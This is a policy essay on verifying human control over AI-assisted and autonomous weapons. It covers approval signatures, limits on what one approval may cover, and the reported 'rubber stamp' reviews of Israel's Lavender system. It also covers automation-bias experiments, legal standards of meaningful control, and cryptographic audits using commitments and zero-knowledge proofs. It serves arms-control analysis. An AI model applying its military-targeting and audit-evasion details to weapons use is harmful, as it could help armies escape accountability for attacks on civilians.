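Extra people do not always add much protection, though. Five people who each miss an error one time in ten would all miss it once in 100,000 cases, but only if they work independently. In 2007, several American crews in a row failed to check missiles at Minot Air Force Base, and a plane flew to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that nobody knew were on board. Anderson attributes this to people relying on others and slacking off. A second signer who receives hundreds of requests a day from a trusted colleague could easily do the same.

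Requiring a second signature also slows approval. If each person needs ten seconds and the message takes two seconds to travel between them, approval takes at least 22 seconds instead of ten. The signers could sit side by side to avoid the second link, but then one commander could more easily order both to sign. If they sit apart and jamming leaves each with a 90 percent chance of getting through, both will get through 81 percent of the time, assuming the failures are independent.

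An army could let any two of several officers approve an attack, so that one casualty would not block every attack. Nuclear planners' interest in this problem helped inspire secret sharing, which two cryptographers invented independently in 1979. Suppose the firing code is 41. A computer draws a line that starts at 41 and rises by 6 with each step. It gives one officer the line's height after one step (47), another the height after two (53) and a third the height after three (59). Any two officers can work back to 41, but one alone cannot, because the line could have any slope. The recovered code does not show which two officers took part, so two separate signatures would give investigators better evidence. The army also needs a rule for succession, because a deputy who inherits a dead commander's key might then hold two keys.

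Together, these measures would make secret automation take more work and leave more witnesses. A foreign government still could not be certain that a person approved the attack, because the army owns the tokens, scanners and cameras and employs both signers.

Jamming creates a different problem for armies that intend to comply. A 200-byte approval takes only 1.3 seconds to send over a slow link of 1,200 bits per second, but the exchange needs the link to work in both directions just before the attack. A commander who keeps losing targets because approvals did not arrive has a strong reason to sign approvals before launch that cover a wider area and expire later.

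### One signature, many targets

An operator could use the same key to sign any of these messages:

- Drone 5 may attack the vehicle in this picture, within 200 metres of its present position, for the next five minutes.
- These ten drones may attack the 100 targets on this list today.
- These ten drones may attack any radar in this area of 400 square kilometres for the next six hours.

All three signatures would be valid. The first message covers a single engagement. The second identifies every target, though the signature does not show whether the signer considered each one. The signer of the third has not seen any of the targets, because the drones will choose them. The drones would be operating as autonomous weapons under the UN expert group's definition, so an army that produced this message to prove human control would be providing evidence that human control was missing.

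Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, defends broad approvals in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). His example is the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition selects its own vehicle within seconds, so approving each strike individually would take 40 operators. Work argues that one deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack is enough if the weapon stays within authorized limits of space and time. He warns that requiring constant supervision could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons.

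Gubrud and Altmann want a human decision for every use of force. If the target is at all ambiguous, they suggest the operator may have to take an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" to select it and another to begin the attack. The commander must also be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. One signature for the CBU-105 would satisfy Work's standard, but Gubrud and Altmann would probably want more. Both sides could read the same authentic record and reach different conclusions about whether the attack was legal, because they disagree about the rule.

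Work's argument is strong when the targets are close together and the attack follows within seconds, since little can change after the signature. It is weaker for a weapon that searches for its targets. The CBU-105 is most effective over an area of about 460 by 150 metres. The American LOCAAS, a small flying weapon meant to hunt missile launchers, could search about 160 square kilometres, more than 2,000 times that area. A school bus could enter the search area after the operator had approved the search. The United States tested LOCAAS but never fielded it, because Pentagon leaders worried that larger and longer searches increased the risk of unintended attacks.

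A rule could therefore limit the number of targets, the area and the time that one signature may cover. The drone could enforce those limits by rejecting any message that exceeded them. If the rule allowed one square kilometre for ten minutes, covering the 400 square kilometres in the radar example for six hours would take 14,400 signatures. A program might generate all of them, but auditors would notice that one person had signed thousands of approvals for adjoining areas within a few minutes. States would have to negotiate the limits, which would probably differ between the open sea and a city.

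Some systems would also produce many records from one human decision. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose turning legal and organizational rules, including military mission plans, into digital instruments that software evaluates whenever an AI system acts. An army using such a system might show investigators 5,000 successful checks of its drones' actions against a mission plan that one officer signed. The checks could help prove that the drones followed the plan, but auditors should count only one human approval.

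An army could publish the average number of attacks per signed approval without identifying any targets. If it made 10,000 attacks under 40 approvals, the average would be 250. But a low average doesn't rule out a broad approval. If 9,900 approvals covered one attack each and another covered 100, the average would be about 1.01. Auditors would therefore also need to ask for the largest number of attacks made under any one approval.

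## Whether a recorded approval shows a real decision

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants to attack. Its reporters had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, according to The Conversation. UPI (2024) puts the number of alleged Hamas targets at 37,000. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one source said the staff who reviewed the targets were often just a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorizing a bombing, to make sure that the person was male.

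At 20 seconds per target, one reviewer could approve 180 targets an hour and all 37,000 in about five weeks of full-time work. If the reviewers had signed each approval with their own keys, every signature would be valid, and the log would correctly record a person in the loop for every target.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) notes that +972 also put Lavender's error rate at 10 percent, which would make about 18 of those 180 targets wrong. Lavender might wrongly flag a man because he has the same name as a Hamas member or has inherited a member's phone number. Checking that the target is male would not catch either error.

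The Israeli military denies this account. It told The Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require them to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm separately for each one.

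Both accounts could be partly true, because an army can issue a directive that its officers ignore under pressure. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. A log of which files each officer opened, and for how long, would help settle the matter.

### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

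*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a person's tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Automation bias contributed to fatal accidents involving American Patriot missiles in 2003, and algorithm aversion contributed to a fatal accident involving the USS Vincennes in 1988.

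For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and was labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

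But changing an answer is not always a sign of bias, because people who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got only 53 percent right, and guessing would have given them 50 percent.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the first survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. For rounds with wrong advice only, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The model adjusts for the cadets' greater skill at the task (77 percent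 correct in practice, against 52 percent for the civilians).

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds analyzed matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. So a cadet who was right at first and kept the answer seems to count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

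The closest study to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments using a replica of an AI targeting system. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that he and two colleagues found participants more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. They found no automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

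This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will defer to any machine. It is weaker evidence that they review targets carefully, because someone can trust a human analyst more than an AI without checking the work of either. Participants also know that nobody will die if they get an answer wrong, and an experiment cannot easily reproduce the conditions of a long shift several weeks into a war.

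Research outside the military suggests that incentives affect whether people check a machine's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies accepted the machine's advice because they had no incentive to check it.

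An army can create the same problem through its orders. According to the extract in Longreads, Israeli officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to check the machine's reasons or the raw intelligence. If that is right, even sceptical officers might have approved targets in 20 seconds because their superiors expected it. Kahn and colleagues would not call that automation bias, since the fault would lie with the army's procedures. They also think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required. In that case, auditors would need a record of who set the required level of confidence. If a commander lowered it from 90 to 80 percent, thousands of people might become targets without the commander considering any of them individually.

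### What a log could record about the review

Suppose an operator receives 240 suggested targets in an eight-hour shift, approves 235 and rejects five, all with valid signatures. Auditors could ask for several other measures, but an army that knew what the auditors were looking for could satisfy most of those measures without reviewing targets any better.

The easiest evidence to record is the time between a suggestion appearing and the operator approving it. Auditors learn most from this time when they compare it with the material supporting the suggestion. If the case for a target rests on eight minutes of video and the operator approved it in 20 seconds, the operator did not watch all of the video in that time. A quick approval may be reasonable if another analyst had already spent two days on the target, so the log should link to that earlier work. If the army sets a minimum of two minutes,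 operators can leave each request open while they do something else. Auditors might then notice hundreds of approvals just after the two-minute mark.

A record of the information on the screen would show what the operator could have known. It might show, for example, that the only picture was 40 minutes old, or that a warning about a nearby school was on a page the operator never opened. The log should also store relevant evidence that the system had but did not display. An army could respond to such logging by displaying 60 pages for every target and telling operators to scroll to the end. More information can also make a suggestion more persuasive without making the review more accurate. In the Israeli experiments, it made participants as willing to follow the AI as they were to follow a human analyst, which helps only if the AI's suggestions are good.

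The share of suggestions that operators reject can show that they approve without checking, if auditors know roughly how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 10 percent of the 240 suggestions, or 24, were wrong. Even if all five of operator 7's rejections were correct, at least 19 of the approvals were mistakes. If only 2 percent were wrong, five rejections would be about right. A quota for rejections would achieve little, because an operator could meet it by rejecting suggestions at random. If 10 percent were wrong, rejecting 24 at random would remove only two or three of the wrong ones on average, leaving the same error rate among approved targets.

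The number of targets per operator indicates whether careful review was possible. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If the same staff had to review them all, they would have less than one hundredth of the time for each. But a fall in staff numbers doesn't prove that review has become worse. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a team of 20 using Maven, an American AI targeting system, did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Many of the 2,000 may have been collecting and passing on information, which software can do without affecting the final decision. An army could also reduce the number of targets per operator without improving review, by adding staff who only repeat a colleague's approvals.

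Auditors would learn more from checking whether the operator consulted a source that the AI had not used. The Israeli military says its directives require a similar independent examination. But it is hard to establish that a source is independent. If Lavender marked a man because he had a phone number that a militant once used, a second database that relied on the same number would appear to confirm the error. Operators could also open an independent file without reading it.

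A stricter method is to have operators record their own judgment before they see the AI's suggestion. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this, so each had their own answer to compare with the advice. Someone who sees the machine's answer first may never form one. Auditors could measure how often the two judgments differed and which was right. But this takes time, and an operator cannot judge thousands of people from scratch. An operator who knows that everyone on the list is a suggested target could also write "militant" every time.

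Planting known false targets among the real ones would test the review directly. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Examiners might change the phone records in an old case so that they point to the wrong man, then see whether the reviewer notices. A reviewer who catches only half of such errors has about a one in 1,000 chance of catching ten in a row. Regular tests may also keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which participants made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with an unreliable one. However, the army must be certain that an approved test target never reaches a weapon. Reviewers may also become careless if they assume that a doubtful target is probably a test. And an army that chooses the tests can make them easy or tell its staff when to expect them.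 An outside body could choose the times at random, but examiners with access to the army's intelligence would probably have to choose the content.

### What a person must decide, and when

A commander's careful decision may not cover the attack that follows. Suppose a commander spends an hour studying a valley, and at 14:00 sends a drone to find and attack rocket launchers there. At 14:20 the drone attacks a truck. The commander made a real decision at 14:00, but governments and lawyers disagree about whether it was enough for the attack at 14:20.

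Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular person or object. By 14:00, the commander in the valley had done much of the first three and could reasonably conclude that rocket launchers were lawful targets, but nobody had yet identified the truck.

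Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when activating an autonomous weapon that has not yet found its target. The same applies to proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, because soldiers can finish assessing it only after they have verified the target. He reads the ICRC as suggesting instead that the operator must finish verifying before launch. The ICRC also holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. If Sari is right, a signed approval at activation cannot be a complete record of verification. Investigators would also need to know what the drone's sensors detected at 14:20 and whether a person or a program judged the truck to be a launcher.

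Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, argue that the required control should depend on the weapon, its mission and where an army uses it. They adapt a scale with five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
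4. A program selects and attacks, but a person can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

The first two levels would be the default, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. Level three could be enough for targets that planners already know and have mapped, or where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present. Level four could be acceptable for weapons that defend occupied sites and vehicles, such as the Phalanx gun. Level five would never be acceptable, which would rule out the attack on the truck. Learned behaviour, swarming and long searches would be reasons for stricter control.

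On this scale, a reviewer who can only accept or reject a machine's choice falls below the default, even if the reviewer takes an hour. That seems sensible, because the reviewer judges only whether the target is acceptable, not whether another target, or no attack at all, would be better. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a reviewer who confirms that a target is lawful has not yet decided whether anyone should attack it. Shereshevsky worries that AI systems will weaken armies' restraint about attacking lawful targets by finding far more of them than armies could find before.

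Some states do not want a fixed standard. The United States deliberately keeps its wording flexible, and Israel would count human judgment exercised in design, planning and activation. Support for human involvement in general is much wider. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote 2018 statements in which Britain promised that its weapons would always be under human control and Russia said it did not doubt the need for such control. China called concepts such as "meaningful human control" rather general and asked for clarification.

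The case for flexibility is strongest for defensive weapons such as Phalanx, which cannot wait for approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this and reject a single rule for all weapons. But they want states to agree on the exceptions in advance, whereas the American wording lets each state judge what is appropriate in each case. Advance agreement would be harder to reach, but it would prevent an army from inventing an exception after an attack went wrong.

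### Why an auditor needs an agreed standard

Three auditors could examine the same authentic record of the attack on the truck and assess it differently. One who accepted Israel's view could find enough human judgment in the planning and activation. Another, using Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, would report a violation because nobody approved the truck as a target. A third, following Sari, would ask how the army completed verification after 14:00. More data would not settle the disagreement between the first two, because both already accept that the drone chose the truck.

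An auditor can establish that an operator spent 20 seconds on a review, but needs a rule to say whether that was too short. Current American policy offers little help. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets to people. An American unit could therefore comply with the directive while approving a list of AI-generated targets at a rate of one every 20 seconds.

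A usable standard would specify the decision and the evidence for it. For attacks on vehicles outside towns, it might require the operator to watch live video of the particular vehicle and check one source that the AI had not used. Auditors could then count the approvals that failed either test. They could also apply Shereshevsky's suggested rule, which would presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Amoroso and Tamburrini's conditions would take more work, because the log would have to show why an exception applied as well as who approved the attack. An army that used the exception for places without civilians would need to record how it knew no civilians were there.

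Any such rule may encourage operators to do the minimum and move on to the next target. States could reduce that risk by also requiring reviewers to catch a set share of planted false targets, which would test their judgment more directly than counting the files they open.

If states cannot agree on a common rule, each army could still deposit a hash of its own secret approval rules, and auditors could later check whether it had followed them. But an army whose rules required only 20 seconds for each target would pass.

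## Proving compliance without revealing military secrets

An auditor who wants to know whether an operator watched live video from a drone before approving an attack may have to watch the same video. Armies have good reason to refuse, because the video also shows how much detail the drone's camera picks up, and a rival who knows that can work out how to hide from it. States are unlikely to accept audits unless auditors can check the decision without learning much else.

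### What a record would give away

Operator 7's attack on an armoured vehicle might leave a recording only a minute long, but an enemy could use almost every part of it:

| Part of the record | What an enemy could learn | What the enemy could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The range and sharpness of the camera | Keep vehicles beyond that range |
| Recognition score | How certain the software must be before it suggests a target | Change a vehicle's outline until it scores too low |
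| Commands | Tactics, such as the direction from which drones approach | Put air defences along the route |
| Limits on the approval | Rules of engagement, the orders on what soldiers may attack and when | Park launchers where operators may not fire |
| Positions | The location of drones and control stations | Shell the control station |
| Times | Tempo, or how many attacks a unit can keep up | Advance when its crews are changing over |

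Some of these secrets last much longer than others. If a control station moves every two days, its old positions are soon worthless to an enemy. Knowing a unit's tempo may help an enemy for months. Footage showing what a camera can see from ten kilometres away is sensitive for as long as the camera is in service, which may be 20 years.

States have given up valuable secrets for arms control before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also accepted inspectors close to sensitive information. This is encouraging, but a drone crew near the front has more to lose from disclosure, because it survives by staying hidden, while a missile silo cannot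 move and satellites could probably find it anyway.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper on inspecting nuclear warheads, recommends asking why each piece of information is classified. A state might share some details, such as how it protects a site, with a treaty partner but not with the public, and then change its security arrangements to compensate. An army could similarly release old call signs and radio frequencies after replacing them, but it could not so easily replace the cameras on a whole fleet.

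### Delay and a trusted intermediary

The simplest protection is to delay disclosure. Altmann's proposed delay of up to about a year would make most positions harmless to reveal, but it would do little to protect secrets about the camera. It may not even protect tactics in a long war, because the same units could still be fighting in the same way 12 months later. But if the army could wait until the war ended, auditors might discover a violation years too late for anyone to respond.

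A trusted intermediary could reduce the number of people who see the records. Altmann suggests one for states that want to build confidence before they have a treaty. The intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording was authentic. It could also review the recordings itself, which Altmann does not propose. For example, inspectors from a neutral country could watch 300 recordings in a closed room at the defence ministry, without phones or notebooks, and report only that 298 showed a human decision and two were unclear.

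The army would then have to trust those inspectors with its secrets. They would remember what they had seen, and foreign intelligence services would try to recruit them. Other governments would also have to accept the inspectors' judgment on the two unclear cases without seeing the evidence. An intermediary that holds only hashes has far less to leak, though more than the scheme's designers claim.

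### What a stolen hash database would reveal

Gubrud and Altmann wrote that a thief who broke into the implementing organization's database would find only "strings of gibberish". Altmann repeated in 2024 that the stolen data would provide no useful intelligence. They are right about the recordings, because nobody could guess every pixel of a video and check the guess against its hash. But the database would also contain the time of each command, and the organization would know which console each code came from.

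Suppose a thief finds that one console produced about four entries a day for three weeks, then 60 between 04:00 and 09:00 on a Tuesday, and then none until Thursday. The enemy already knows an offensive began on Tuesday, but the entries also show how many attacks that crew could make before it stopped, and that it needed two days to recover or get more ammunition. If other consoles have no entries, the army was probably holding those units in reserve.

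American courts face a similar problem with secret surveillance orders. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a system that publishes a code for each order. They noted that in a district with little crime, news that a particular judge had approved surveillance could alert a criminal gang. To hide the judge's identity, a higher court could publish the code, or the judge could sign it as an unnamed member of a group of judges.

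An army could leave out the console's identity and deposit codes in batches. If it combined each day's records in a Merkle tree and deposited only the root, a thief would find one code per day whether the army had made five attacks or 500. But the army would have up to a day to alter a record before depositing the root.

The army would also have to fill the tree with dummy entries, because the size of a proof that an attack belongs to the tree can reveal roughly how many entries the tree has. Dummies make audits slower. To find 300 real records, auditors would have to open about 600 entries if 10,000 of 20,000 were real, and about 30,000 if only 10,000 of a million were.

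A thief who steals the hash of a short record can also work out the record by guessing. Auditors might want to check a target code and a time without handling the video, so the army might deposit a separate hash of just those two items. Suppose there are a million possible target codes and the time is recorded to the nearest second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so there are about 86 billion possible records for each day. The thief can hash each one until the result matches the stolen hash. A single gaming graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so this would take less than a minute and a half.

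The army can prevent such guessing by adding a long random value to each record before computing its hash. Frankle and colleagues add 256 random bits, which have about 10^77 possible values. The thief would have to try every possible record with every possible value, which no computer could finish. The army keeps the value and hands it over with the record when auditors ask. Each record needs its own value, because an auditor who learned a shared value from one record could use it to guess all the others.

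Cryptographers call such a code a commitment. It hides the record, but the owner cannot later claim that it stands for a different one. Frankle and colleagues suggest that national security agencies may prefer "perfectly hiding" commitments, which conceal a record even from someone with unlimited computing power. These would suit secrets that must last 30 years. But each such commitment fits many possible records, so an army with enough computing power could find a false record that matches. The auditors would be relying on the fact that no known computer can do this today, while the army's secrets would be safe even if one could.

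### Revealing one field at a time

Random values also let an army safely reveal only part of a record, as Gubrud and Altmann want. Suppose a record has eight fields: the operator, the drone, the time of approval, the time of launch, the target, the position, the picture and the recognition score. The console adds a different random value to each field, hashes each result and combines the eight hashes in a Merkle tree, and the army deposits the tree's root.

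An investigator later asks whether the approval came before the launch. The army hands over the two times and their random values, plus two hashes that cover the other six fields. The investigator recomputes the root and confirms that both times belong to the original record, without learning the position or seeing the picture. Some digital driving licences use a similar method so the holder can show a date of birth without revealing an address.

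A treaty would have to say which fields investigators may request. Otherwise the army could call the operator's code secret whenever revealing it would not help its case. The army should also decide in advance how precise each field needs to be. If the console stored only an exact position, the army could not later reveal just the district, because the district would not match the hash. The console could store the district as a separate field, but then nobody could confirm that the district and the position agreed without seeing both.

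Fields that are harmless on their own can reveal secrets when an enemy collects many of them or combines them with other information. An enemy learns little about the software from one recognition score, but if an army reveals 300 scores and the lowest are all just above 0.80, the enemy can infer the threshold. The enemy may also be able to use the time and district of an attack to match it with a video on social media, which could show what type of vehicle the drone found and in what weather. To avoid this, the army would need a way to prove a fact about the fields without revealing the fields themselves.

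### Proving a statement about a secret log

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She privately prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair.

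Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. If every pair matches, he can be fairly confident that the tenth does too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts again. Suppose he finds 443 marbles in each. The bags must have held the same number, but he cannot tell that it was 31, because he does not know that each bucket already held 412.

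If the bags really held 31 and 34 marbles, Alice could cheat by preparing one uneven pair, with 415 in one bucket and 412 in the other, so both would end up with 446. But Bob would leave that pair until last only one time in ten. If they repeated the test three times with new buckets, she would escape detection one time in 1,000.

An army could use mathematics in place of buckets to prove this statement: every firing in this sealed log has an earlier valid authorization from a registered key. It would work roughly as follows:

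1. The army deposits two roots, one for the log of firings and one for the log of signed approvals. It has already registered its operators' public keys.
2. All sides agree on a checking program. For each firing, the program looks for an approval of an attack by that drone on that target, checks the signature against the registered keys, and checks that the approval came first. It also recomputes both roots, so the army cannot substitute a different log.
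3. Software translates the program into a long list of equations.
4. The army's computer solves the equations using the secret records, and turns the solution into a short proof with the help of random numbers.
5. The implementing organization checks the proof on its own computer.

One of the program's checks shows what the equations look like. If operator 7 approved the attack at 14:02:05 and the drone fired at 14:02:07, the gap is two seconds, which is 10 in binary. The army has to write the gap with a fixed number of binary digits, and each digit *d* must satisfy *d* × (*d* − 1) = 0. Only 0 and 1 do. No such digits can add up to a negative number, so if the operator signed after the launch, the army cannot solve the equations. (A further equation rules out a gap of zero.)

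The two roots, the registered keys, the checking program and the proof are public. The targets, times, positions, signatures and identity of the operator who approved each attack stay secret. Outsiders still learn the maximum number of firings the program can handle, so the army should use the same maximum every month.

Such a proof covers every firing in the log, including rare violations that a random audit could miss. But it can establish only what a program can check. An approval after 20 seconds would count the same as one after an hour's study, unless the statement being proved included a minimum time.

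Requiring proof that every attack came after its approval could also prevent an honest army from proving its compliance, because a single inaccurate clock could make a legal attack appear to come before its approval. A more practical rule would allow a few exceptions, say 20 records in 10,000, and require the army to open those records to auditors.

The checking program must contain the rule, which is a problem if the rule is secret. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park propose using cryptography to reconcile secret laws with public accountability. An army could similarly prove that it had followed its secret approval rules, but outsiders could not tell how weak those rules were. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) sets a better standard for surveillance in a democracy, with a fully public procedure and secrecy only for the details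 of each investigation. For weapons, that would mean publishing the minimum conditions for an approval while hiding the targets.

### A working system for secret court orders

The system that Frankle and colleagues built for court surveillance orders gives the best idea of what such proofs require. American police can get a court order requiring a company such as Google to hand over a suspect's data. Judges often seal the order and forbid the company from telling the suspect. In 2016, Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. That year, the authorities also arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

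In the proposed system, a judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger that nobody can edit, along with the date when the seal expires. The police post a commitment to their request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the judge's order. For example, the proof can show that both contain the same email address without revealing the address. The company then posts a commitment to the data it hands over, along with a proof that it handed over only what the order allowed. A forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge.

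A proof that named the matching order could reveal which judge had approved it and when. The police can instead prove that their request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders, without showing which. Frankle and colleagues measured the cost on a computer with 16 processor cores, using records of up to 1,232 bytes:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Time to make a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
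| Time to check a match with one named order | A few milliseconds |
| Time to check a match with one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
| Size of the file needed to make one type of proof | Up to hundreds of megabytes |

An army could use the same method to prove that each firing matches one of 1,000 approvals. At two minutes each, 10,000 proofs would take about 14 days on one such computer, or less than a day on 20 of them. The implementing organization could check them all in under an hour. These figures are rough, because checking signatures and times would add to the work, while proof software has become faster since 2018. Either way, the cost is small for a defence ministry. Proofs about video would take far more computation, because even a minute of video is thousands of times larger than the records in this test.

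Before anyone can make or check this type of proof, someone has to use random numbers to generate the files that the software needs, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions generate the files together, since the result is safe if even one of them destroys its numbers. That would suit rival states, because each would need to trust only itself. Some newer types of proof avoid this setup.

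The system can also produce totals without pooling the secret figures behind them. Suppose three allies made 12, 30 and 7 attacks and want to publish only the sum. They agree to keep only the last two digits of any sum, so the first ally can split 12 into 45, 88 and 79, which add up to 212. It keeps one of these numbers and gives one to each of the other allies, who split their own figures in the same way. Each ally then adds up the three numbers it holds and publishes the last two digits of the sum. If these are 26, 51 and 72, they add up to 149, so the total is 49 attacks, and no ally has learned another's figure. In Frankle and colleagues' test, 12 simulated appeal courts added up figures from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds.

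The comparison between courts and armies fails because the two can't rely on the same assumptions about trust. Frankle and colleagues assume that judges will post their orders honestly, and they expect the police and the company to watch each other, because either could report the other to a judge. If the police and the company conspire, they can post nothing, or a false but consistent story, and the system will not detect it. An army faces this risk from the start, because everyone who handles its records serves the same government.

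Judges have also been slow to adopt the system. In 2018 MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where some of the system's designers worked, quoted the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith calling it a "proof of concept" that he hoped courts would embrace. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) still treated cryptographic accountability as a set of new ideas that Congress might eventually write into law.

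Newer research extends the method from records to programs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of work on computer science and law, describes using zero-knowledge proofs to verify certain properties of software used in an investigation. An army might similarly prove that its secret firing program always requires a signed approval, and so show inspectors less of the code. It would still need remote attestation to link the proof to the program the drone had loaded.

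### What warhead inspectors have tried

Nuclear weapons states have worked on a similar problem for decades. Before a state gets credit for dismantling a warhead, inspectors must confirm that the object in the container is a real warhead without learning how it works. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) says an ideal method would clear every real warhead, raise an alarm at every fake, and reveal nothing else about the object.

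The usual approach is an information barrier, a system of equipment and procedures that measures a secret object and displays only an agreed answer. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. Plutonium gives off gamma rays that reveal its mix of isotopes (variants of the same element), but a state may want to keep the exact mix in its weapons secret. The British-Norwegian device calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and shows only whether it is above an agreed threshold.

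The partners tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, with European inspectors present. They then improved its accuracy and tested it on standard samples in 2014. By 2015 it could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom said the remaining challenge was to interpret its results when nobody knew what was in the container.

A threshold is also fairly easy to cheat. Glaser and colleagues point out that once both sides have agreed on one, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. It could put a lump of weapons-grade plutonium in the container and keep the rest of the warhead.

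Britain and Norway also rehearsed inspections in which they played invented countries. In 2008 and 2009, Norway hosted as the nuclear power and Britain sent the inspectors. They swapped roles in December 2010 at a British nuclear weapons site. The British hosts put security first and answered questions without volunteering anything. They withheld the building's design plans and would not discuss how they had made the warhead container. The Norwegians left with an incomplete picture of the site. They could not judge whether their seals would hold, and they could not rule out that the host could fool the radiation detector.

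That exercise suggests that secrecy could undermine audits of engagement logs even when the host cooperates. The hosts had no warhead to hide and wanted the research to succeed, yet ordinary secrecy about a building and a container left the inspectors in doubt. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that before a real inspection, inspectors would need long discussions, several visits, and procedures that both sides had agreed in detail.

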